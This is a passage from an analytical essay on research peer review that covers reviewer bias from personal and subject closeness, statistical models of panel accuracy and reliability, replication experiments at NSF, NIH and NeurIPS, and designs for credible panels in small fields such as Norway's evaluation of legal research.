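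That effect is modest, but it appeared even though the research was finished and the question was narrow, which should have left little room for it. It also persisted among reviewers several steps from the author, who had little to gain by being kind. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that people near each other in the network tend to belong to the same school of thought and agree about what counts as sound work. If so, excluding coauthors leaves much of the effect in place, because the remaining reviewers still have intellectual conflicts of interest.

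### Harder on their own subject

All these reviewers knew whose work they were judging, or could easily find out. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) hid the names in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* and found the opposite.

Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real competition for research ideas on endocrine diseases at a US medical school. The 142 evaluators included specialists in these diseases and researchers who had never worked on them. Each evaluator received 15 of the 150 proposals at random, without the authors' names, and worked alone to score them from 1 to 10. The researchers then measured the distance between evaluator and proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords for the proposal with those for the evaluator's own papers.

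Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The most distant evaluators scored proposals 1.1 points higher than the closest ones did, or about 0.9 points higher after allowing for some evaluators being more generous in general. Evaluators who had never published on these diseases gave nearly 0.4 points more on top of the 1.1. Proposals were assigned at random, so the difference can't be due to specialists receiving better or worse ones.

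Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that specialists were marking down their competitors and found none. Scores fell steadily with closeness, rather than dropping sharply for the very closest evaluators. The effect was no stronger for novel proposals, which might have threatened an evaluator's own work, and it did not vary with seniority. They concluded that specialists see more of a proposal's faults. This is plausible, but the experiment was not a hard test of rivalry because few established professors would have felt threatened. The people submitting ideas had published about a tenth as much as the evaluators on average, and the first prize was $2,500 and a better chance at a small grant.

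In *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) deliberately created rivalry in a laboratory. Participants made pictures, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed one another's entries. When participants competed for rewards, their reviews were less fair and they agreed less with one another. They rejected more pictures, but the average quality of those accepted did not improve because more good pictures were rejected too. Making pictures for a small payment is very different from pursuing a research career, though the incentive to mark down a rival is presumably stronger when a career depends on it.

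Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. Novelty can't be assigned at random, so the finding relies on statistical controls, and the novel proposals may in fact have been weaker. The penalty did not detectably depend on how close an evaluator's own work was to the proposal. If reviewers do undervalue unfamiliar ideas, bringing in outsiders will not necessarily correct that.

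### From proposals and people to a finished program

| Study | What reviewers judged | Who counted as close | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Grant applications | Someone who had cited the applicant | Some favor, better judgment, slight net gain |
| Zinovyeva and Bagues | Candidates for promotion | Adviser, colleague or coauthor | Favor outweighed knowledge |
| Severin and colleagues | Grant applications | Someone the applicant had suggested | About 0.5 points higher on a scale of 1 to 6 |
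| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Finished manuscripts | Someone nearer in the coauthor network | About 0.1 points higher per step on a scale of 1 to 4 |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Short proposals without names | Someone working on the same subject | About 1 point lower on a scale of 1 to 10 |

The last study may differ from the others because closeness to a subject and closeness to a person have opposite effects, and hiding names leaves only the effect of closeness to the subject. A retrospective panel always knows whose program it is reviewing, so both effects will be present, and the studies with visible names suggest that the net effect will usually be favorable. NIH is the most relevant comparison because its reviewers knew both the subject and the applicants' names, and they still favored applicants in their own area.

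None of the studies looked at a verdict on a whole program, which reviewers make after the results are available. A distant reviewer who could not have told whether a proposed method would work can then see whether it did, provided that the field has clear tests of success. Close reviewers should therefore have less of an advantage than they did with proposals. But the manuscripts at PLOS ONE show that favor does not disappear when the work is complete.

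Second, a reviewer's tie to one grantee affects the verdict on the program much less than the verdict on that grantee's project. If a reviewer adds a full point to the grade of a friend who has one of 20 equal grants, the program's average rises by 0.05 points. A reviewer who believes in the program's whole approach, or needs its budget line to continue, may add something to every grade. When judging a program, a panel should therefore worry more about loyalty to the field than about individual friendships.

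Distant reviewers also bring habits from their own disciplines. In the Swiss data, mathematics and physics applications scored 0.45 points higher than medical ones after adjustment. Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2026), in *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, classified more than 1.3 million sentences from 39,280 later reports for the same funder and found that reviews in the social sciences and humanities were longer and more critical than those in other fields. The study did not examine ties, but it suggests that a sociologist and a physicist who think equally well of a program may write very different reports.

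### When distant reviewers do better

A funder choosing between close and distant reviewers is trading bias against knowledge. To see what the choice depends on, suppose that n reviewers each score a program and the funder takes the average. Each score is the program's true merit plus a bias b, shared by all reviewers of the same kind (close or distant), and an individual error with mean zero and variance s². The individual errors of any two reviewers have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

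The panel's mean squared error, meaning the average squared gap between its score and the true merit, is then:

**b² + s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n**

The first term does not depend on n, because every score contains the same bias and averaging can't remove it. The second term is the variance of the average individual error. The sum of n errors has a variance of ns² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1)rs² from the correlations between them. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which gives the second term. As the panel grows, this term approaches rs², so an error of b² + rs² remains however many reviewers the funder hires.

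In this invented example, close reviewers have a bias of 0.5 and an individual variance of 0.36, and their errors are independent. Distant reviewers have no bias but an individual variance of 1.44, so the standard deviation of their errors is twice as large. The table gives the panel's mean squared error for two versions of the distant reviewers.

| Reviewers | Close | Distant, independent errors | Distant, r = 0.2 |
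|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

With three reviewers, the close panel is more accurate. With five, the distant panel is slightly better if its members' errors are independent, and its lead grows as reviewers are added. The two panels are equally accurate when n equals the difference between their variances divided by b², which is 1.08/0.25, or about 4.3. This threshold is very sensitive to the bias. If b were 0.25 instead of 0.5, a funder would need 18 distant reviewers to do better than 18 close ones.

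The last column shows what happens if distant reviewers rely on the same reputations. People who can't assess the work themselves may look at where the grantees work, which journals published them and what well-known people say about them. If one of these signals is misleading, it misleads several reviewers at once. At a correlation of only 0.2, the distant panel never becomes as accurate as the close panel, because its error can't fall below 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.288, while the close panel's error falls toward 0.25.

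Close reviewers, like outsiders, may make the same mistakes as one another. If close reviewers' errors also had a correlation of 0.2, the distant panel would be more accurate, but only if both panels had at least 26 reviewers. Few funders could recruit that many outsiders, and a small field would not have 26 close reviewers.

A mixed panel can be more accurate than one made up entirely of close or distant reviewers. If reviewers' errors are independent, two close and two distant reviewers would have a mean squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.34 for four close reviewers and 0.36 for four distant ones. The distant members halve the bias, and the close members reduce the random error. Pairing collaborators with rivals could cancel even more of the bias, but only if their biases were about equal in size.

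The choice of reviewers also depends on what the funder wants to know. If reviewers are equally generous to every project in a program, their bias raises all the grades equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Close reviewers would then be the better judges of which projects did best, even if they grade the whole program too generously. The ranking becomes unreliable when they have friends on only some of the projects. Generosity toward the whole program matters most when the funder is deciding whether to continue it or comparing it with another program.

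### What a funder would have to measure

None of the studies supplies all the numbers in the formula. The easiest to estimate is the difference in bias between close and distant reviewers. To estimate it, the funder would ask both groups to score the same projects independently, before any discussion, because discussion makes their errors more alike. With the invented variances and independent errors, 20 projects and three reviewers of each kind per project would estimate the difference to within about 0.34 points, with 95 percent confidence. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.5 points but not one of 0.25.

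Such a comparison shows how far apart the groups are, but not which is right. In the medical school experiment, specialists scored proposals about a point lower, which could mean that they were too harsh or that everyone else was too generous. To find out, a funder needs later evidence of merit that doesn't come from the same reviewers, such as whether other teams could reproduce the results and whether anyone used them. Li used citations for this purpose at NIH, but citations also come from people in the field, which is a drawback.

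The individual variance, s², and the correlation, r, are harder to measure because the scores mix them together. The variance a funder sees among reviewers of the same project is, on average, s²(1 − r). Boudreau and colleagues found that scores were no more spread out among distant evaluators than among close ones. That seems to contradict the invented example, in which distant reviewers have four times the variance, but it could also mean that distant evaluators' errors were both larger and more correlated.

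Distant reviewers with a variance of 1.44 and a correlation of 0.75 would show a spread of 0.36, the same as the close reviewers in the example. A panel of five would have a mean squared error of 1.15, more than three times that of five close reviewers. A funder looking only at the scores would see a panel that agreed rather well.

Telling these cases apart requires independent scores for many projects, a record of each reviewer's ties, and a reassessment of the projects some years later. A large agency could collect this data within a few funding rounds. A funder with one program of 20 grants can't do so alone, but it could keep its records in the same form as other funders and pool them. Until it has the data, it can try several plausible values in the formula. If close reviewers do better with some values and distant reviewers do better with others, the funder has no statistical reason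 to rely on either group alone.

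## Would a second panel reach the same verdict?

A funder that commissions one review can't tell from the report how much of the verdict depends on the program and how much on who was on the panel. To find out, it would need a second panel to judge the same work without knowing the first panel's verdict. Researchers have run tests like this on grant proposals and finished papers. Independent reviewers agree more about which work is weak than about which is best.

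### How reliability grows with the size of a panel

Inter-rater reliability measures how closely independent reviewers of the same work agree, usually on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1. A common version is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the projects. At 0.75, which researchers often treat as good, the other quarter of the variation comes from the reviewers and the circumstances of the review.

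Suppose that the merit of the projects has variance v and that each reviewer adds an independent error with variance s². The reliability of one reviewer, now called r, is v/(v + s²). Averaging n reviewers divides the error variance by n and leaves v alone, so the reliability of the average is v/(v + s²/n). Replacing s² with v(1 − r)/r gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

**n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)**

The result is also the correlation we would expect between the average scores of two separate panels of n reviewers.

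| Reviewers | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

These values of r are realistic. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian funders. A single reviewer had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviewers who typically read an application raised this to 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

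Reliability can be low even when reviewers give similar scores. At the Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, reviewers' scores were on average 0.54 points from the application's mean, on a scale from 1 to 7. That was the smallest gap of the four, but Dam also had the lowest reliability, 0.18. At the Kavli Trust, the average gap was 1.00 and the reliability was 0.26. Scores varied about twice as much at Kavli, so its reviewers could disagree more and still tell the applications apart better.

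Retrospective panels can give nearly every program a high grade, as NIOSH's own panels did. A second set of panels might well have given all five programs high scores again, but in a different order. The ranking would then be unreliable for a director who needs it to decide where to move money.

The panel's working methods also affect n. If four people sign a report but only two read each project, n is 2 for each project's grade. With r = 0.3, the grade's reliability is 0.46, compared with 0.63 if all four had read the project.

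### Agreement without accuracy

The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If the reviewers all make the same mistake about a project, the calculation counts the mistake as part of the project's merit, and the estimated reliability goes up.

Suppose r is 0.3, but only half of what reviewers agree on is merit and the other half is the reputation of the grantee's laboratory. The scores of two panels of five would still have a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between a panel's scores and true merit would be only 0.58, compared with 0.83 if the reviewers had been agreeing about merit alone. Adding reviewers would move the two panels toward perfect agreement, but the correlation with merit could never exceed 0.71.

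Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. They also argue that if mistakes are unavoidable, it may be better for different committees to make different ones, because then no type of work is rejected every time. This matters most in a field with a single main funder, because if its reviewers share a blind spot, researchers using the approach they overlook have no other main funder to apply to.

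Disagreement can even be a sign of expertise. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists whom the funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed more than ordinary panel members, by about 15 percent of the average gap, though they had expected the specialists to agree more. They warn that very high agreement may mean the reviewers are too alike to notice what the others have missed.

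### Proposals judged twice

Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published the best-known early experiment in 1981. They took 150 proposals that NSF had already decided on, 25 funded and 25 declined in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and sent them to new reviewers, just under four per proposal on average. The new average ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.60 to 0.66. They then ranked each field's 50 proposals by each set of ratings. About a quarter of the proposals were what they called reversals, in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Chance alone would have produced reversals for half the proposals, and they concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its own qualities and half on chance.

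In *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, Harnad (1985) thought this was too dramatic. He argued that the count of reversals adds no information beyond the correlations, and that NSF's program directors had not made their decisions by ranking a sample of half funded and half rejected proposals. They had also read the reviewers' comments, which the count leaves out. His most useful objection is that the panels were small. With four reviewers, a correlation of 0.62 implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that eight reviewers would have raised the correlation to about 0.77. The experiment therefore shows how well panels of four agree, and "luck" is a fair description of the result only if the funder will never use more reviewers.

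Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, got a much worse result when they reproduced the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on which reviewer got the application than on the research. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, and when projects differ little in merit, v is small and reliability is bound to be low, whoever the reviewers are. The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers cannot rank good applications, but it doesn't show that they would miss a bad one.

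The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tried two methods at once on 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences. A conventional panel chose 11, and the applicants, who scored one another's proposals, chose 10. Only three proposals were on both lists, according to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, though chance alone would have produced about one. The two methods used different kinds of reviewers, so the comparison can't show how much two conventional panels would have differed.

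In the commentary *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford, who helped evaluate the trial, says that no number of additional reviews would have produced a stable ranking. This claim is stronger than the formula supports, because with any reliability above zero the ranking would eventually settle, though perhaps only with far more reviewers than any funder could find. Stafford attributes the instability to reviewers applying different standards, with some emphasizing methods and others possible impact. If so, a larger panel would give a more stable average of differing opinions about what matters, and the funder could improve the process more by deciding what matters before asking for reviews.

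### Finished papers judged twice

A conference paper is closer to what a retrospective panel sees, because the research is complete. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test in 2014 as the conference's program chairs. Their successors repeated it in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes that second test. In both years, each copy of a paper normally had at least three reviewers, who did not know the authors' names.

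| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | About half |

The 2021 figure slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew both copies after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6 percent of the remaining papers.

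If each committee had three reviewers, a correlation of 0.59 implies a reliability of about 0.32 for one reviewer. That is hardly better than the figure for NSF proposals in the experiment by Cole, Cole and Simon. These numbers give little support to the idea that reviewers agree much more about results than about plans. One reason may be that conference reviewers, unlike a panel that meets five years later, still have to guess how important a paper will become.

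Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior committee members why they had disagreed and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 percent of the responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline. In 45 percent, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent, they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers for what it considered a fatal flaw, even though one committee had accepted them. For a funder, these missed problems are a better argument for a second panel than the averages are, because a second opinion changes little when a project is borderline but keeps the funder from building on a wrong proof when it finds one.

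The committees agreed least on which few accepted papers the conference should single out for longer talks or special attention. One committee would have chosen 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, with only three in common. European Research Council panels make a similar judgment when they grade projects as breakthroughs, though the number of breakthroughs isn't limited. A funder should be cautious about treating a single panel's list of breakthroughs as a list of the funder's best projects.

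Other evidence from grant applications supports the same conclusion. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time on whether the poorer applications were good enough to fund, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time for the best ones. Part of this gap arises because two reviewers can differ widely about a poor application and still both put it below the funding cutoff. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

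### Does discussion help?

Retrospective panels almost always discuss the work before they agree on a report, and discussion makes members of a panel agree more with one another. In the simulated NIH reviews, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.67 within a panel after discussion. But agreement between different panels that discussed the same applications was −0.05, no better than chance.

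Author replies and discussion among reviewers barely changed the agreement between the two committees at NeurIPS in 2021. The correlation between their scores was 0.575 before and 0.586 after. Similarly, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues reported in 2012 that panel discussion did not improve the reliability of reviews of medical research proposals.

The same problem may appear in the 2014 data. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in a reviewer's score, after correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, came from opinions shared with the paper's other reviewers. If so, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should have had a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same committee had influenced each other and so shared opinions that the other committee did not.

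A unanimous report is weak evidence that another panel would reach the same verdict. An easy remedy is for panel members to score the projects privately before the meeting, exchange facts and arguments, and then score them privately again. The funder should keep both sets of scores. The first set shows how much the members agreed independently, and comparing it with the second shows whether the discussion moved them because someone pointed out an error or because someone was persuasive.

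### Checking verdicts against citations

Two panels can only show whether a verdict is repeatable. To learn whether it is right, researchers usually turn to citations, despite their drawbacks.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of the 414 accepted papers and found essentially no correlation with the reviewers' quality scores (0.05). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had come out elsewhere, and found a weak correlation of 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference between the two correlations may be statistical, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores can weaken a correlation.

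Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with citations, and predicted them better than quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and attracts readers. A retrospective panel could similarly err by favoring the grantees who explain themselves best.

Results for grants are similar. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study of 130,000 NIH grants, in which a score one standard deviation worse than the average for funded grants was associated with 15 percent fewer citations. A reanalysis found that the scores had predictive value only in the top 2 percent, and almost none from there to the top 20 percent. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and reports either no relationship or a weak one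 between reviewers' rankings and later success measured by citations. Disagreement among reviewers does not seem to identify hidden successes either. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (2018) examined 227 funded applications and reported a null result.

National research assessments provide larger comparisons, using work already published. Italy's evaluation agency, in its assessment of research from 2004 to 2010, had a random sample of journal articles graded twice, once by reviewers and once by a formula based on citations and the journal's standing. The agency called the agreement good or more than adequate, and used it to justify grading some work by formula and the rest by review. Alberto Baccini and Giuseppe De Nicolao disputed this in 2016, pointing out that the agency's own statistic lay between 0.09 and 0.42 in every field except economics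 and statistics. The statistic is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and they noted that the usual guidelines rate values in that range as poor or at best fair. Agreement was moderate in economics and statistics, but that panel had followed a substantially different procedure.

Baccini and De Nicolao have the stronger case, at least for single articles. The reviewers could see where each article had appeared, which should have pushed their grades toward the formula's, but agreement was still low.

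Assessments tend to agree more about whole institutions than about individual publications. In the UK, an official review published in 2015 found only weak agreement between REF grades and citation measures for individual publications. Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman argued in 2019 that the comparison should be made by university, because the REF is meant to grade universities' departments rather than single papers. At that level, citation measures agreed quite well with the panels in physics, clinical medicine and public health. Traag, Marco Malgarini and Sarlo Scipione then used Italian data to compare reviewers with each other as well. Agreement was again generally higher for institutions, and in some fields citation measures agreed with reviewers about as well as two reviewers agreed with each other.

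A panel's overall grade for a program should be more repeatable than its grades for single projects, because errors about individual projects partly cancel out when averaged. Errors by individual reviewers cancel out in the same way over a large panel. A program with 20 grants gets less of this benefit than an assessment covering hundreds of papers. If the panelists shared an enthusiasm for the program's whole approach, that bias would not cancel out.

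### Hindsight and reputation

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue that more reviewers or more agreement can't guarantee a correct decision, because nobody can verify a paper's novelty or importance when the decision is due. A retrospective panel has more evidence, because it can find out whether anyone used the work and whether the results held up.

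Knowing how projects turned out helps a panel judge what a program achieved, but it can distort the panel's view of how well the program chose them, because people who know an outcome tend to think they could have predicted it. Suppose a program sensibly funds ten risky projects, each with a one in ten chance of a major success. There is a 35 percent chance that all ten will fail. A panel that sees ten failures will be tempted to conclude that the program officer chose badly. A second panel will be tempted to conclude the same because it knows the same outcome, so agreement between the two would not show that the choices were bad.

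A panel can limit this by having members read the file as it stood on the day of the decision and record whether the choice was reasonable before they see the results. This is hard in a small field, where most reviewers already know which projects succeeded, but it would work for lesser-known projects.

Reputation can produce agreement in a similar way. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports an experiment in a Dutch competition for early-career awards of €800,000. Half the panelists, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Leaving out the proposal had no detectable effect on the rankings, which suggests that the panelists relied heavily on the CV. That may have been sensible, since a good record is some evidence of ability, but two panels that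 read the same CVs will tend to agree even if neither has examined the research.

The same doubt applies to the finding that NIH scores predict success in the top 2 percent. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that this may reflect the Matthew effect, the tendency of already famous scientists to receive more credit for similar work. Fame would raise both their scores and their citations. Reviewers at NeurIPS did not have the authors' names, so reputation probably contributed less to the agreement there. Retrospective panels know every name, so they might agree with each other more than the NeurIPS committees did without being more accurate.

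### Are retrospective panels too kind?

A second panel could also repeat the first one's verdict because both were too generous. In NSF's own 2017 summary of COV reports, the most common comments were that the process was good, the staff were excellent and more money was needed. The high grades at NIOSH and the European Research Council are another reason to suspect that panels are too generous.

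The call for more money is more suspect than the praise for the review process. With a fixed budget, NSF can't give every program more, and a COV doesn't have to say which programs should get less. Every program can have a good review process, however, so unanimous praise for the process may be true.

COVs do criticize programs, but most of the recommendations NSF's auditors counted for 2001 concerned procedures, which a program can change without admitting that it funded the wrong research.

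The panelists are also probably able to find fault, since reviewers of grant proposals agree more readily about weaknesses than about strengths. But the two tasks differ in the consequence of saying no, because rejecting a proposal leaves the money in the field and condemning a program may not. The experiment by Cole, Cole and Simon offers slight evidence that consequences affect ratings. The new reviewers, who knew that their ratings would decide nothing, scored proposals about 7 percent lower than NSF's reviewers had.

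At least three explanations fit the praise, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The programs are good | Panels criticize weak programs clearly | Include projects that other teams have already failed to reproduce, and see whether the panel's grades for them are low |
| Reviewers depend on the funder | Reviewers are harsher when the funder can't identify them | Collect private grades, signed by a random half of the members and anonymous for the rest |
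| The charge invites praise | Reviewers are harsher when the questions require a choice | Ask a random half whether quality was "appropriate", and the rest which fifth of the awards contributed least |

Assigning anonymity to COV members at random, if they believe the promise of anonymity, avoids a problem with the simpler method of comparing members who apply to the program with those who don't. These two groups also differ in other ways. Non-applicants are more likely to come from another field or country, and in the medical school and Swiss studies, distant and foreign reviewers gave higher scores. A funder could therefore find no difference between the groups because applicants' dependence on the program and non-applicants' distance from it had made them equally lenient.

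A large agency could run tests like these. NSF would need about 63 reviewers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Its 18 COVs in fiscal year 2001 had more than 100 members in total, so two years of reviews would have provided enough reviewers.

Until someone runs them, the panel's charge is the explanation to address first, because a funder can change it at no cost. A reviewer who thought a program was mediocre could honestly have answered "appropriate" to NSF's 2008 question about the quality of funded projects. If a funder instead asks which awards it should not have made, and what to cut if the budget fell by a tenth, even a friendly panel has to name something.

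## How do small fields put together a credible panel?

A funder that can't find knowledgeable reviewers without ties can still decide which ties to accept and how much influence to give reviewers who have them. Each of the eight remedies below removes some ties but leaves others, and most also reduce the panel's knowledge.

### Reviewers from abroad

A foreign reviewer usually has a different employer from the people under review, relies on a different national budget and doesn't need their support for a promotion. Panels in the UK's research assessment, by contrast, consist largely of academics from the universities they grade. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) describes a study by Pinar and Unlu of 1,790 submissions to the 2014 exercise. Departments with a member on the panel tended to score higher for their research environment, even after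 allowing for their size and research income. The panels may have drawn their members from departments that were better in other ways, but a foreign panel would avoid the suspicion that members favoured their own departments.

Dutch universities bring in outside committees, usually with foreign members, under shared rules called the Strategy Evaluation Protocol. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel has used mainly foreign panels to review its research one discipline at a time. Rons, De Bruyn and Cornelis, who helped to run the method, describe it in *Research Evaluation per Discipline* (2008). A coordinator who belongs to the discipline but is not involved in the research under review chooses about as many experts as there are teams. The teams may suggest experts, and the coordinator and the university's vice-rector for research check for links between the experts and the teams. A team may also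 reject an expert if it can show why that person would not be objective, though teams rarely did so.

Each expert reads the files of all the teams, or as many as they feel able to judge, and rates their own expertise on each. The university gives more weight to scores from experts who know the team's subject better. This lets the panel draw on its specialists' knowledge, but it also gives the most influence to the people most likely to have an intellectual conflict. The university can at least use the self-ratings to check whether experts closer to a subject score it differently.

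By 2008, 101 experts from 18 countries, working in 11 panels, had reviewed 93 teams and returned 550 forms, or about six per team. If the panels had been of equal size and every expert had rated every team in the discipline, there would have been about 850 forms. Some of the gap arose because chemistry used different experts for each team. The rest may be because some experts did not feel able to judge all the teams, even within their own discipline.

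The ratings were high, with 8 out of 10 the most common score on nearly every measure. Rons and colleagues could compare the ratings with citations in four disciplines. The teams with the highest citation impact were all rated highly, but so were some teams with below-average impact. The ratings therefore contained some information about quality. The university did not have a Belgian panel judge the same teams, so nobody knows whether using foreign reviewers made a difference.

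Foreign reviewers can still be coauthors or rivals of the people they judge, and often will be in a field that is small worldwide. They may also lack essential local knowledge. The Brussels university preferred foreign experts except when a discipline required national ones, and it gave law as an example.

### Norwegian law, from appointment to report

Norway used foreign reviewers to evaluate legal research. The Research Council of Norway, the country's main public research funder, invited 11 institutions to take part. Nine agreed, and the council evaluated six.

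The Research Council of Norway's *Evaluation of Legal Research in Norway 2019* (November 2019) set the rules for the evaluation. Each institution's board wrote part of the committee's charge, so that the committee could judge the institution against its own goals. The law faculty board at the University of Oslo, for example, issued its charge in *Terms of Reference, Evaluation of Legal Research in Norway (JUREVAL)* (August 2020). This makes a review more useful to the institution but also lets it steer the committee toward questions it expects to answer well. The Research Council limited that risk by setting common criteria for all institutions.

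The institutions could nominate committee members, but the Research Council appointed them. It chose seven legal researchers, all working abroad: three in Denmark, two in Sweden and two in the UK. The committee as a whole had to know the Norwegian research system and its funding, and to judge research that appears mostly in Norwegian, which Danes and Swedes can usually read. Choosing most members from neighboring countries kept this knowledge on the committee, but probably also meant more professional ties to the researchers under review than a panel from further away would have had.

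Each member had to sign a statement that they had no direct relationship or connection with the institution. The Research Council recorded members' impartiality when it appointed them. According to the charge from the University of Bergen, members also had to confirm their impartiality after they received the data and before they made any assessment. The second check is useful because reviewers may not know whose work they will assess until they receive the files.

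The institutions assessed themselves and supplied examples of their effects on society. Sivertsen, Fossum and colleagues (2021) compiled statistics on staff, spending and publications for the committee. The committee considered research from the previous 10 to 15 years, along with each institution's plans. It wrote a report on each of the six institutions and one on the whole discipline. The institutions had two weeks to point out factual errors in the drafts about them, and the committee decided what to change. Each board then had to publish its position on the findings along with the report.

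In the Research Council of Norway's *Evaluation of Legal Research in Norway* (2021), the committee said that Norwegian legal research was in good condition and could meet a high international standard. It considered only about 30 percent of the publications genuinely international and thought more of the work deserved readers abroad. It also found that unequal funding made it very difficult for the smallest institutions to reach the highest level. The committee did not have enough data to properly assess diversity and research integrity, one of its four criteria.

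Review panels often ask for more money, but this committee found that funding for law in Norway as a whole was sufficient for high-quality research. The University of Bergen singled out this finding in its response. A Norwegian professor on the committee would have had good reason to avoid saying this, whereas the foreign members' own budgets were not at stake. The finding is what we would expect if working abroad had made the members more independent, but it is only one case, and they may have been comparing Norway with poorer systems at home.

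A foreign panel can still have too few people who know each subject. *Expert panels evaluating research* (Langfeldt, 2004) studied six earlier international evaluations of Norwegian research and found that panel members had little overlapping expertise and divided up much of the work, so the choice of members may have decided the conclusions. Seven people covering all of law could easily have the same problem, since the committee's verdict on tax law would be one person's opinion if only one member knew the subject.

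The Research Council still uses international experts for such reviews, according to its page *Evaluations of specific subjects and thematic areas*. The page lists an evaluation of the humanities and social sciences starting in 2026.

### Outsiders who vote, insiders who testify

A funder can give most of the votes to people from neighboring fields and question the insiders as witnesses. The FDA's limited waivers apply a similar arrangement to individual advisers. In Brussels, team leaders could attend every session except the last, which was for the experts only.

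Giving outsiders a majority takes the decision away from people who depend on the program, but a bare majority gives little protection. If a panel has four outsiders and three insiders, and the insiders vote together, they need to persuade only one outsider to win. If the insiders are witnesses without votes, they have to persuade three of the four outsiders.

Even a panel of outsiders may never discover an approach's main weakness if it hears only from people who believe in it. So the panel should choose its own witnesses, including critics and people who have left the field, and ask all of them about the program's most important claims.

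Experts from neighboring fields also have interests of their own. In *Selecting competent referees to assess research projects proposals*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Viel (2013) examined a register of 1,545 experts that the Italian research ministry uses to find reviewers. In 37 of 205 scientific fields, none of the academic experts officially belonged to the field. One medical field had 12 academic experts, all from other fields, including six from the same one. Abramo and colleagues warn that a small group of outsiders could dominate the assessment of such a field. If the two fields compete for money, the outsiders may have an incentive to judge harshly, which could bias the review as much as insiders' leniency would.

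Direct evidence on this remedy is scarce. A funder could test it by having an ordinary panel and a panel of outsiders with witnesses review the same program, then checking later which judged it more accurately.

### Do strict rules produce ignorant panels?

Müller (2026), in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, argues that conflict-of-interest rules can do more harm than good in specialized fields. He has applied for research money and judged applications for almost four decades. Many of the best-qualified reviewers have worked with likely applicants, he says, so strict rules lead agencies to choose people who are distant from the subject. These reviewers can't assess the substance of a proposal, so they rely on surface signs such as good organization, prestigious partners and the right vocabulary. He argues that the problem gets worse as research becomes more specialized.

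Harrus (2015), who organized reviews at NSF and NASA, writes in *Examination of the scientific review process* that availability and conflicts of interest limit the choice of reviewers more than expertise does. Staff often recruit generalists before seeing the proposals.

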